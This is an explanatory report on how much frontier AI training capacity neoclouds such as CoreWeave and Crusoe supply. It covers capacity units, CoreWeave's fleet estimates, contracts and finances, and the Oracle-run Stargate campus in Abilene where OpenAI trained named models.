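# How much frontier AI training capacity neoclouds supply, and which rules reach them

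## What neoclouds are and how training capacity is counted

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda and Nebius are among the best known. Older cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also rent out AI chips, but alongside many other products, such as storage, databases and web hosting.

Neoclouds matter for AI policy because some of the companies that build the most capable models rely on rented hardware. Of the five main frontier developers, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They rent from providers such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. The other three are Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, which draw on their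 parent companies' fleets, and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which has mostly used its own data centers. How much of these developers' capacity comes from neoclouds, and whether rules for cloud companies or for very large training runs apply to a neocloud, depends first on definitions. The sources disagree about which companies are neoclouds, and they count capacity in units that cannot be added together.

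### Hyperscalers, and the trouble with Oracle

Hyperscalers are companies that run worldwide networks of very large data centers. According to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the chips and money going into AI, the term usually covers Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and "sometimes Oracle". Meta has no cloud division and is included only because of its size.

Some publications are inconsistent about whether Oracle, a database company that came late to renting out AI chips, is a hyperscaler. In February Fortune (2026) listed Oracle among the hyperscalers, but in August it named only the other four. Gizmodo's *Nvidia Wants to Decouple Its Reputation From Meta, Amazon, Google, and Microsoft* has four hyperscalers in its subtitle and five in its text.

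The argument for counting Oracle as a hyperscaler is how much it buys. Epoch AI puts its capital spending at about $7 billion in 2023, $11 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, the last figure being roughly half of what Meta spent in 2025. Oracle leases its data centers, so most of that money goes into computing equipment, and Epoch AI attributes to it 7 to 8 percent of the data-center sales of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Others might exclude Oracle because its overall cloud business is in a second tier behind those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) names only those three as examples of traditional hyperscale providers.

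Nvidia also groups its customers, but doesn't name them. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress split data-center revenue into "Hyperscale", which covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and "ACIE", which covers AI clouds, industrial customers and enterprises. Chief executive Jensen Huang confirmed to an analyst that neoclouds are in ACIE and put the number of hyperscalers at "five or six". Epoch AI infers that Oracle is one of them, because Nvidia had earlier referred to the "top five cloud providers and hyperscalers" and there is no other obvious candidate for the fifth place.

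Estimates of the neocloud share depend heavily on which companies are grouped together. For much of 2024 and 2025, Nvidia attributed about half of its data-center revenue to large cloud providers, a group that excludes Meta. Epoch AI calculates that including Meta would raise the figure to about 60 percent. Under its newer split, Nvidia reported $37.9 billion from Hyperscale and $37.4 billion from ACIE for the quarter ending in April 2026. ACIE includes government-backed national projects, factories and companies that equip their own data centers as well as neoclouds, so the split doesn't show that neoclouds buy half of all AI chips. Nvidia's revenue also excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so a neocloud that buys only from Nvidia has a smaller share of all AI computing than of Nvidia's sales.

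In what follows, "hyperscaler" means Amazon, Google, Microsoft or Meta, and Oracle stands on a line of its own.

### Start-ups and former bitcoin miners

Neoclouds differ commercially from general-purpose clouds in the size and length of their contracts. General-purpose clouds started out selling small amounts of computing by the hour, but AI developers want thousands of linked chips, reserved for years and delivered on a fixed date. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* (2026), a newsletter survey of six neoclouds, puts the largest deals at around 100,000 chips.

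Neoclouds have two main origins. Network World's *Neoclouds gain momentum in a supply-constrained world* (2026) lists CoreWeave, Lambda, Crusoe and Nebius as relatively new start-ups, and IREN and TeraWulf as cryptocurrency miners that are switching businesses. The switch makes sense because bitcoin mining and AI both need a large grid connection and dense racks of hot machines. ITPro's *Dawn of the neoclouds* quotes someone in the industry as saying that, when demand arrived, the miners were the only people who knew how to supply eighty kilowatts to a rack and remove the heat.

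The boundary between the two groups is unclear. Crusoe began in 2018 by burning stranded natural gas at oil wells to power small data centers, and did not sell its bitcoin business until June 2025. Nscale, a British neocloud, grew out of a bitcoin miner's data-center arm. Nebius is what remained of the internet company Yandex after it sold its Russian businesses. Lambda, founded in 2012, spent a decade selling hardware and cloud services to researchers.

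A former miner's current business matters more for counting. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* separates miners that only host other companies' machines (Core Scientific, Cipher Digital, TeraWulf) from IREN, which owns both the power and the chips. The third group, CoreWeave and Nebius, sells a fuller software platform on top. Yet Synergy lists Core Scientific among the leading neoclouds, while Measured AI treats it as CoreWeave's landlord. Adding up the megawatts of every company on Synergy's list therefore risks counting some CoreWeave chips twice.

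### Four roles at one site

The confusion goes away if one keeps four roles apart: landlord, chip owner, cloud operator and user. Take four invented companies.

Dry Creek, once a bitcoin miner, owns a building in Texas with a 140-megawatt grid connection. Tern, a neocloud, leases the building and fills it with 48,000 Nvidia GB200 chips bought with borrowed money. Halyard, a large general-purpose cloud company that has run short of capacity, rents all the chips from Tern for five years and offers them under its own brand, with its own accounts and billing. Orrery, an AI developer, rents them from Halyard and trains a model on them.

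Orrery's supplier depends on how capacity is counted. Dry Creek would appear in a table of landlords with 140 megawatts, and Tern would appear in a table of chip owners with 48,000 chips. Halyard and Tern would both book cloud revenue from the same machines. The three companies also differ in what they know about who uses the chips. Halyard has a contract with Orrery, but Tern may know only that Halyard has taken the whole building, and Dry Creek may know only how much electricity the building uses. A legal duty on "the cloud provider" could apply to Halyard, Tern or both, depending on its wording.

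Microsoft, for example, rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI. In Ward County, Texas, Measured AI reports that a former mining company is the landlord, Nscale is the tenant installing the chips, and Microsoft is buying the resulting service. One company can also hold all four roles, as Google does when it trains a model on its own chips in its own building.

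### Units: H100-equivalents and IT power

Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents (H100e) rather than number of chips, because a new chip can do several times the work of an old one. A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Most frontier training runs now use this compact 8-bit format.

Electricity offers a second measure, one that outsiders can sometimes observe. IT power is what the computing equipment at a site can draw, including servers and networking but not cooling. The two measures drift apart as chips improve, as figures from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) make plain:

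| Chip | H100e per chip | IT power per chip | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 1,453 W | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.66 | 871 W | about 750 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.53 | 2,090 W | about 1,210 |

Tern's 48,000 chips provide about 121,000 H100e of computing capacity and draw about 100 megawatts of IT power. H100s drawing the same power would provide only about 69,000 H100e, so a power figure without the chip type leaves computing capacity uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

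A whole facility draws more power than its computers do, and companies often announce a figure without saying which of the two they mean. To estimate a facility's peak power, Epoch AI by default multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and by 1.4 for everyone else. Dry Creek's building, for example, needs 140 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of equipment. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI allows a 10 percent chance that this figure refers to whole facilities.

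H100e is also limited because it compares chips by their theoretical peak speeds, and Epoch AI cautions that a chip's real usefulness depends on the job. Contracted power and backlog, two other numbers common in company announcements, do not measure present capacity. Contracted power covers sites that may still be under construction, and backlog is contracted revenue that a provider has not yet earned.

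### Owned, used, and used for what

The capacity a company owns can differ widely from the capacity it uses. Google's chips serve DeepMind, its search and advertising business, and outside customers, including Anthropic. Meta owns a large fleet of chips and rents more. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company in its ownership data and under the developer in its usage data, so adding the two datasets would count those chips twice.

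Sales figures also overstate the capacity in operation, because Nvidia books a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, often a server maker, and the chips start running weeks or months later. The delay matters because the stock of chips grows so fast. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), a one-quarter delay makes the capacity in operation at the end of 2025 about a fifth smaller than the capacity sold, and a two-quarter delay makes it two fifths smaller.

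Developers use their capacity for training runs that produce models, for research experiments, and for inference, which means running finished models for users. Most experiments are far smaller than training runs and test ideas before anyone commits to a big run. Only the first use is training in the sense that applies to most thresholds based on computing power, and it may be the smallest of the three. Based on reported figures, Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development. In 2024, research and development took a larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. If experiments also took most of the research and development capacity in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's total.

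### What "frontier-scale" means

How big does a site have to be to train an advanced model? A useful marker is 10²⁶ operations in total, a figure that recurs in US reporting rules. Take 50,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers, where the chip's peak is half its 8-bit speed, or about 989 trillion operations per second. No training run reaches the peak, because chips wait for data and for one another, so assume that 40 percent of it becomes useful work:

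50,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.98 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

10²⁶ ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 5.06 million seconds, or about 58 days

The length of the run depends on utilization and number format. At 30 percent utilization, it takes 78 days. In 8-bit format at the original utilization, it takes 29 days. The 16-bit run would take about 24 days in Tern's building.

An installation of 50,000 H100s is not large by current standards. It needs about 73 megawatts of IT power and equals about 3 percent of the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A neocloud with a tiny fraction of the world's chips could therefore host an entire run of 10²⁶ operations, provided that its chips form one computing cluster, meaning machines joined by a network fast enough for them to work on a single task. Chips spread across unconnected sites would not qualify. Distance is becoming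 less of an obstacle, though. Kress told investors that one Google product can link up to 960,000 Nvidia chips across several sites.

The marker is also becoming outdated. Epoch AI found that the computing power used in the largest language-model training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data on closed models after early 2025. A run five times as large would need the same 50,000 chips for most of a year, or 250,000 chips for 58 days.

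### Three different shares

"The neocloud share" can mean the share of all AI chips that neoclouds own, their share of the capacity that frontier developers use, or their share of the capacity used for frontier training runs. Suppose the world has 100 equal clusters and neoclouds own 12 of them. Frontier developers use 40 clusters, 8 of which they rent from neoclouds. Two of the 40 are running large training runs, and one of those two belongs to a neocloud. The shares are then 12 percent, 20 percent and 50 percent, and the last falls to zero if the developer moves the run at the neocloud to a cluster owned by another kind of company.

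Public data measure the share of chips owned, but only approximately. Epoch AI bases its estimates on chip makers' revenue, analysts' figures and company statements. It checks individual sites against permits and satellite photographs, in which the number and size of the cooling units indicate the IT power inside. Epoch does not count neoclouds separately. The four hyperscalers and Oracle together held 71 percent of capacity at the end of 2025, and most neoclouds fall within the remainder in an "Other" category that also includes national AI projects, research laboratories and ordinary companies.

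The share of chips used by frontier developers is only partly measured. Epoch AI estimates a total for each of the five developers, but the ranges are wide. Its estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. Epoch AI does not fully break down these totals by supplier. Contracts and company filings fill some of the gap, but who uses a given data center, and how much of it, is often secret.

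There are no public figures for training runs alone. Developers do not publish which site trained which model, and a contract with a neocloud does not show whether the chips are used for training, since a developer can use them for a training run one month and to serve users' requests the next.

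## CoreWeave and its contracts with Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

CoreWeave is by far the largest neocloud, and as a listed company it publishes its power capacity, its debts and its biggest customers' shares of revenue. It started out mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, according to Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* (2025), and launched its cloud platform in 2020. Epoch AI reports that CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is bigger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If neoclouds supply much of the capacity for frontier training, CoreWeave's accounts should contain a good part of the evidence.

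### From 70 megawatts to 1.7 gigawatts

All of CoreWeave's chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of AI chip that Nvidia makes. The company reports "active power", which serves equipment already in operation, separately from contracted power.

| Date | GPUs | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 17,000 | 10 MW | – |
| End of 2023 | 53,000 | 70 MW | – |
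| End of 2024 | 250,000 | 360 MW | 1.3 GW |
| End of 2025 | – | over 850 MW | 3.1 GW |
| End of September 2026 | – | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW |

The GPU counts come from the documents CoreWeave filed in March 2025 before its initial public offering. The power figures for 2023 to 2025 come from CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, and those for September 2026 come from EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave's revenue rose from $229 million in 2023 to $1.9 billion in 2024 and $5.1 billion in 2025.

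CoreWeave has grown faster in 2026 than it planned. Early in the year, it expected to end the year with about 1.7 gigawatts. It had 1.5 gigawatts by the end of June, after adding nearly 500 megawatts in one quarter, according to The Energy Mag (2026). It passed 1.7 gigawatts by the end of September and now expects more than 1.85 by the end of December.

Of the four roles at a site, CoreWeave is the chip owner and usually the cloud operator, but rarely the landlord. It leases its data centers and is only now starting to develop its own, beginning with a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey. One landlord is the former bitcoin miner Core Scientific, under a 12-year contract that Blockspace valued at $10.2 billion. CoreWeave therefore depends on other companies to finish data centers on time, and in November 2025 it announced delays at several because one of those companies had not.

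### How Epoch AI turns megawatts into chips

CoreWeave published power figures for every quarter of 2025 but no GPU count. Epoch AI estimates that count using a public method, so readers can see which steps rely on data and which on assumptions.

It begins with the power per chip. Epoch AI takes CoreWeave's megawatts to be IT power, which is the usual practice among companies that rent out computing. During 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts:

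290,000,000 W ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,472 W per GPU

Nearly all of these were Nvidia H100s or H200s, which draw the same power, so 1,472 watts can serve as the figure for that generation. An independent calculation from server specifications gives 1,454 watts, so the figure looks reliable.

At the end of 2022, CoreWeave's GPUs drew an average of only 588 watts each, which suggests they were older, smaller models. Epoch AI excludes them from its estimate of the 2023 fleet and assumes that CoreWeave retired half of them that year, freeing about 5 megawatts. That leaves 65 megawatts of new H100s, or about 44,200 chips.

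It is difficult to estimate which chips CoreWeave added in 2025 because it was installing several generations at once and does not publish the split between them. Its active power grew by 60, 50, 120 and 260 megawatts in the year's four quarters. Some of that power went to H100s and H200s, and some to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for which Epoch AI estimates 2,080 watts per B200 and 2,258 watts per B300. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave buys each model in the same proportion as Nvidia's customers outside China do overall.

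Epoch AI also has to allow for the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, because older models made up more of Nvidia's earlier sales. It sets the delay at one quarter for the first half of 2025, 0.8 of a quarter for the third quarter and 0.4, or about five weeks, for the fourth. CoreWeave's presentations support the one-quarter delay, since they indicated three months between buying GPUs and earning money from them. Epoch AI bases the shorter delays partly on cost, because at $30,000 to $40,000 or more per GPU, storing a whole quarter's purchases would tie up billions of dollars. CoreWeave's managers also told investors that they installed more than 50,000 Blackwell chips within weeks once the late buildings were ready.

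Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with varying inputs and estimated that about 247,000 GPUs, or roughly 532,000 H100e, were added in 2025. Together with about 249,000 older chips, that makes 497,000 GPUs in operation at the end of 2025, or 781,000 H100e, with a 90 percent range of 758,000 to 805,000. The GPUs added in 2025 therefore made up about half of the chips and provided two thirds of the computing capacity.

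That range is probably too narrow, because it accounts for errors in Nvidia's sales volumes, the installation delay and the power drawn by Blackwell chips, but not for the possibility that CoreWeave bought a different mix of chips from other customers. Filling all 490 megawatts that CoreWeave added in 2025 with H100s would have added about 333,000 H100e, while filling them with B200s, at about 2.53 H100e each, would have added nearly 600,000. Epoch AI's figure is in the upper part of that span, which is reasonable because more than three quarters of the new power arrived in the second half of the year. If the figure is wrong, it is more likely to be too low, because CoreWeave makes a point of being among the first to install each new Nvidia model.

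Epoch AI checks the result in two ways. First, it calculates how much the estimated fleet should have earned in 2025. Assuming $2 an hour for an H100 or H200, $3 for a Blackwell chip and 80 percent utilization, it arrives at $4.93 billion, close to the actual revenue of $5.1 billion. But CoreWeave mostly sells on "take-or-pay" terms, under which customers pay for the chips they reserve whether they use them or not. If customers were paying for nearly every chip, the same prices would imply about $6.2 billion. The check could therefore reveal that the estimate was wrong by a factor of two, but not by 20 percent.

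The other check compares computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch AI multiplies CoreWeave's 850 megawatts by the ratio at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas (864 H100e per megawatt) and gets 734,000 H100e, 6 percent below its main estimate. This agreement is only weak support for the estimate, because the two ratios should differ more. Abilene's chips are Blackwells, which by Epoch AI's own power figures should give about 1,200 H100e per megawatt, while about half of CoreWeave's chips were older and less efficient. One possible explanation for Abilene's low ratio is that the site had power capacity for chips that had not yet arrived.

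Some chips that CoreWeave had bought were still waiting for power at the end of 2025. Counting them raises Epoch AI's estimate from 497,000 GPUs (781,000 H100e) to about 520,000 GPUs (852,000 H100e). Epoch AI describes the waiting stock as 79,000 GPUs, but that cannot be right, because it would bring the total to 576,000. Its other inputs suggest that the waiting chips would use between 58 and 80 megawatts, enough for roughly 26,000 to 38,000 Blackwell chips, so the figure of 79,000 is probably in H100e. The total of 852,000 H100e is still plausible, but 781,000 is the right figure for present capacity.

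A similar calculation puts the fleet at roughly 1.8 million H100e in September 2026. CoreWeave had added about 850 megawatts since December, which would provide about a million H100e if Blackwell chips filled all of it, at about 1,200 H100e per megawatt. The true figure may be somewhat higher because CoreWeave has also begun to install Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

### Microsoft

Microsoft has dominated CoreWeave's revenue since 2024. Its master agreement with CoreWeave dates from February 2023, according to Bakshi Finance, and its size is undisclosed. The payments are easier to follow:

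| Year | Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 35% | $81 million |
| 2024 | 62% | $1.2 billion |
| 2025 | 67% | $3.4 billion |

At Epoch AI's assumed prices, $3.4 billion rents about 130,000 Blackwell chips or 195,000 H100s for a year. Microsoft could therefore use a large part of CoreWeave's fleet, though the exact number of chips depends on prices that neither company publishes.

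In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had withdrawn from some of its agreements with CoreWeave over missed deadlines, as Converge Digest (2025) recounts. CoreWeave denied that any contract had been cancelled, and Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue rose that year.

Public filings don't show what Microsoft does with the chips. Microsoft could use them to run its own products or train its own models. It could also rent them out again, including to OpenAI, as Halyard does with Tern's chips in the earlier example. CoreWeave's accounts would list Microsoft as the customer in every case.

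### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

In 2025 CoreWeave began signing very large contracts directly with AI developers. OpenAI signed its first in March, shortly before CoreWeave went public, committing up to about $11.9 billion through October 2030, according to Bakshi Finance. The two companies signed a new master services agreement in May, and in September OpenAI placed an order under it for up to about $6.5 billion through May 2031. The March and September commitments total up to about $18.4 billion, excluding any other orders under the May agreement.

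Fortune (2025) reported from CoreWeave's share-offering documents that Meta was already a customer before 2025, along with Nvidia, IBM and the AI developers Cohere and Mistral. In September 2025, Meta placed an order worth up to about $14.2 billion, running through December 2031. In its results for that quarter, CoreWeave (2025) said the order was to power "next-generation workloads" and that Meta could expand the deal substantially.

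Dollar amounts over five or six years are hard to picture as hardware. At $3 an hour, a Blackwell chip costs $26,280 a year to rent. Spreading each contract evenly from signing to expiry gives these rough equivalents:

| Customer and date | Maximum value | Per year | Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $11.9 billion | $2.1 billion | about 81,000 |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | $6.5 billion | $1.1 billion | about 44,000 |
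| Meta, September 2025 | $14.2 billion | $2.3 billion | about 86,000 |

Each of these orders could cover more computing capacity than the 50,000 H100s that can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in two months. The chip estimates may be too low, because a large customer may pay less than $3 an hour. The machines also start months after the signing, so the payments cover a shorter period and more chips would be running at the peak. The estimates may be too high where a contract is worth "up to" some amount, because that is a maximum the customer may never reach.

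Anthropic signed with CoreWeave later, in April 2026, adding a neocloud to a supplier list dominated by larger clouds. CoreWeave's backlog grew from $55.6 billion in September 2025 to about $104 billion in June 2026, but that increase covers all customers' orders, so it does not show how much Anthropic ordered.

### Why backlog is not capacity

The chips for these contracts start operating some time after signing, because CoreWeave uses the contracts to finance them. A customer promises to pay for a fixed amount of capacity, and CoreWeave borrows against that promise to buy and install the equipment. It earns revenue only after the equipment is installed. CoreWeave's backlog figure includes some estimated amounts, and all of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available.

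OpenAI had committed up to $11.9 billion to CoreWeave by March 2025 and up to $6.5 billion more by September. Yet CoreWeave states in its annual report that no customer except Microsoft reached 10 percent of its 2025 revenue, so OpenAI and Meta each accounted for less than about $510 million. At Epoch AI's prices, that amount would pay for about 19,000 Blackwell chips, or 49,000 H100e, over a full year. If most of OpenAI's capacity started in the last few months of the year, the number of chips running in December could have been several times higher, but it was still far below the contracted capacity.

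*CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier, and that its backlog reached $132.5 billion. At that quarter's pace, CoreWeave would need about nine years to clear the backlog. Its committed contracts averaged about five years at the end of 2025, so it cannot deliver everything on time without a much larger fleet.

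CoreWeave was running about 37 percent of the power it had under contract. During the quarter it contracted for more than 900 additional megawatts but switched on only about 200. It raised its revenue and profit forecasts but left its year-end forecast for active power unchanged (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). More than 1.3 gigawatts of the contracted power is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain, but it is unknown how much of that is operating.

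Revenue has also become a poorer guide to capacity. CoreWeave's managers said prices rose about 25 percent across its products in July 2026 and another 10 percent later in the quarter. Revenue grew 42 percent from the second quarter to the third, while average active power grew roughly 28 percent. Anyone repeating Epoch AI's revenue check for 2026 at 2025 prices would overestimate the number of chips.

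CoreWeave also needs money to turn its backlog into running machines. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September. Its operations earned $207 million in the quarter, but interest cost $846 million, and it lost $709 million overall. Yields on some of its bonds had recently passed 16 percent, a sign that investors saw a serious risk of default, and its shares had fallen more than 40 percent in a month, according to Wheatley (2026), in *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat and raising*. CoreWeave has said it doesn't intend to sell more unsecured debt at such rates through 2027.

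CoreWeave's customers are now providing more of its cash. The company expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, and chief executive Michael Intrator told analysts that most of the capital for 2027 would come from customers and from hardware partners such as Nvidia. More than $3 billion of the $9 billion relates to equipment already in operation, according to Global Data Center Hub. The rest is presumably for capacity that customers cannot use yet, so a payment to CoreWeave does not prove that the chips it covers are running.

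### What ties CoreWeave to training

CoreWeave sells a service that suits training. It offers its own version of Slurm, a program that researchers use to schedule large jobs, and connects its chips with the fast networks that training needs. Its annual report distinguishes smaller sites, placed near users so that a model can answer them quickly, from larger sites that can support training, for which distance to users matters less. The report contains nothing more specific about which buildings are used for training, and it doesn't name the sites or their customers.

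The average CoreWeave site is too small for a frontier run. Dividing active power by the number of data centers gives 7 megawatts per site at the end of 2023, 11 a year later and 20 at the end of 2025. Even with Blackwell chips, matching the computing capacity of 50,000 H100s takes about 41 megawatts. But some sites are larger than the average, and CoreWeave describes many of its facilities as designed to grow from tens to hundreds of megawatts. A single 100-megawatt site full of Blackwell chips, like Tern's, would be more than enough if one customer had most of it.

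Evidence that a frontier developer has trained its main models on CoreWeave's chips is much weaker. CoreWeave's annual report gives the sums and end dates of the OpenAI and Meta orders but doesn't describe either as reserved for training. Meta's "next-generation workloads" could be training runs, research experiments or a new product with many users. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia, which develops the Nemotron language models, uses neocloud chips for at least some of its AI research and model development. Nvidia is a CoreWeave customer, but Epoch AI doesn't name the neocloud, and Nvidia is not one of the five main frontier developers.

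Even if a contract named training as its purpose, the customer could switch the chips to inference later. CoreWeave advertises this flexibility and calls its infrastructure "fungible". An order that lasts until 2031 will span several generations of models, so OpenAI could train on its chips for the first year, while they are new, and use them to answer ChatGPT's users for the remaining four or five.

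In 2025 OpenAI and Meta each provided less than 10 percent of CoreWeave's revenue, so together they directly rented less than a fifth of what it sold, for training and all other uses combined. Any further capacity that CoreWeave supplied for frontier training that year must have been rented through Microsoft or by smaller customers. The share rented directly could be larger from 2026, as the direct contracts come into effect.

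CoreWeave is better placed to know whether its chips are being used for training. Its software schedules customers' jobs, monitors the network and the health of each chip, and finds "stragglers", slow GPUs that hold up the others working on the same task. In this data, a training run across tens of thousands of chips looks quite different from many separate copies of a model answering questions. CoreWeave probably sees less of some customers' work, because they rent bare machines and run their own software. But where it operates the scheduler, it could often tell that a very large training job was under way, even if its contract was with Microsoft and it did not know whose model it was.

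## Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas

CoreWeave names its largest customers in its accounts, but not the models they train. Much more is public about a campus in Abilene, Texas, including who built it, who owns and who uses the chips, and two of the models that OpenAI trained there. It is hard to decide whether any of the campus counts as neocloud capacity.

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centers for OpenAI across the United States. President Donald Trump announced the plan in January 2025, with OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as its main backers.

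### Who does what

Crusoe built the eight-building campus, which needs about 1.2 gigawatts of power in total. Oracle owns the chips, runs them as part of Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and rents them to OpenAI. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists three further partners (Lancium, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure), so several companies may share the role of landlord.

The campus looks different depending on which role one counts:

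| Role | Company | Capacity at full size | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Crusoe | 1.2 GW of facility power | Neocloud |
| Chip owner and cloud operator | Oracle | 1,019,000 H100e | Oracle |
| User | OpenAI | 1,019,000 H100e | Frontier developer |

Counting capacity by chip owner makes the most sense at Abilene. Crusoe supplies the buildings and power, while OpenAI gets its computing from Oracle, so the campus counts toward Oracle's capacity and adds nothing to the neocloud total. This choice greatly affects that total, because the campus's 1,019,000 H100e is more than CoreWeave's entire fleet at the end of 2025.

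Crusoe is a neocloud because of a separate business, Crusoe Cloud, which rents AI chips directly to the people who use them, as CoreWeave does. The Oracle chips at Abilene are not part of Crusoe Cloud. Counting Crusoe's construction projects as part of its cloud would greatly overstate how much computing it supplies.

A planned expansion next to the eight buildings has a different customer, Microsoft. In a fact sheet, Oracle (2025) described a possible 600 megawatts of extra capacity near the site. OpenAI later planned to expand the whole campus to 2.1 gigawatts, then decided to put the extra capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the US sites. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 megawatts. If Microsoft owns the chips there, as Oracle does next door, the expansion is hyperscaler capacity. It would be neocloud capacity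 only if Crusoe bought the chips and rented them to Microsoft, which is roughly what Nscale is doing in Ward County.

### From one building to eight

Each building at Abilene holds about 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and has 103 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a regularly updated page on the site, dates the build-up as follows:

| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Computing capacity |
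|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 127,000 H100e |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 255,000 H100e |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 509,000 H100e |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 764,000 H100e |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |

At full size, Abilene has the second-largest computing capacity of any AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, after SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. It ranks third by IT power because an Amazon campus in Indiana draws more electricity. The Amazon campus has less computing capacity than Abilene because its chips are less efficient.

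The two 2025 dates rest on satellite images, company announcements and a regulatory filing. The September 2026 date is the most solid, because Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told investors that day that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI takes "delivered" to mean that the chips were installed and ready to use.

Epoch AI extrapolated the November date from the progress of an earlier building. In March 2026, building 8 looked about as finished as building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 began operating roughly seven months after that, so Epoch AI added seven months to March. But on November 20, Oracle described the campus as "nearly complete", so some of the last 255,000 H100e was probably not yet running. The safest estimate for late November is between 764,000 and 1,019,000 H100e.

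According to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, Magouyrk said that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its fiscal first quarter, which ended in August, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 GPUs between March and May. The two quarters add up to about 200,000, which is what buildings 3 to 6 hold, so Epoch AI's total looks right. But its date for buildings 3 and 4 may be slightly early, because by the end of May Oracle would have delivered about 169,000 GPUs in total (430,000 H100e), not the full 200,000.

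Epoch AI checked its CoreWeave estimate against an oddly low ratio from Abilene, 864 H100e per megawatt. The site data show that Abilene provides about 1,240 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Dividing the first two buildings' chips by their facility power, about 0.3 gigawatts, gives roughly 850 H100e per megawatt. The ratio of 864 was therefore probably a figure for facility power, and Epoch AI should not have multiplied it by CoreWeave's IT power. Without that check, the CoreWeave estimate has little support besides the rough comparison with revenue.

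### The models OpenAI trained at Abilene

OpenAI and Oracle have both linked Abilene to named models. OpenAI writes in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that it trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. According to TraeAI's copy of the post, the site runs on Oracle's cloud and uses Nvidia GB200 systems.

The other model is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI introduced in September 2026. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI said it trained the model in its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. A week later, Magouyrk told investors that OpenAI had trained Astra at Abilene, and Oracle repeated the claim in its November statement.

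This is much better evidence than any linking CoreWeave to frontier training, because the customer and the supplier agree on both the model and the place. OpenAI may still have done some of the work elsewhere, such as the experiments before the main run.

A run on 100,000 GB200 chips would go far past the marker of 10²⁶ operations. With the same assumptions as before (16-bit numbers and 40 percent of peak speed):

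100,000 × 2.53 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second

At that speed, the chips perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days and about 5 × 10²⁶ in 60 days. Astra's actual total depends on how long the run lasted and which number format OpenAI used.

The first two buildings together hold about 100,000 chips, so a run on more than 100,000 chips probably also used some in building 3 or later buildings. If so, at least part of the run took place in the spring or summer of 2026. In late May, such a run would have used about 60 percent of the chips Oracle had delivered.

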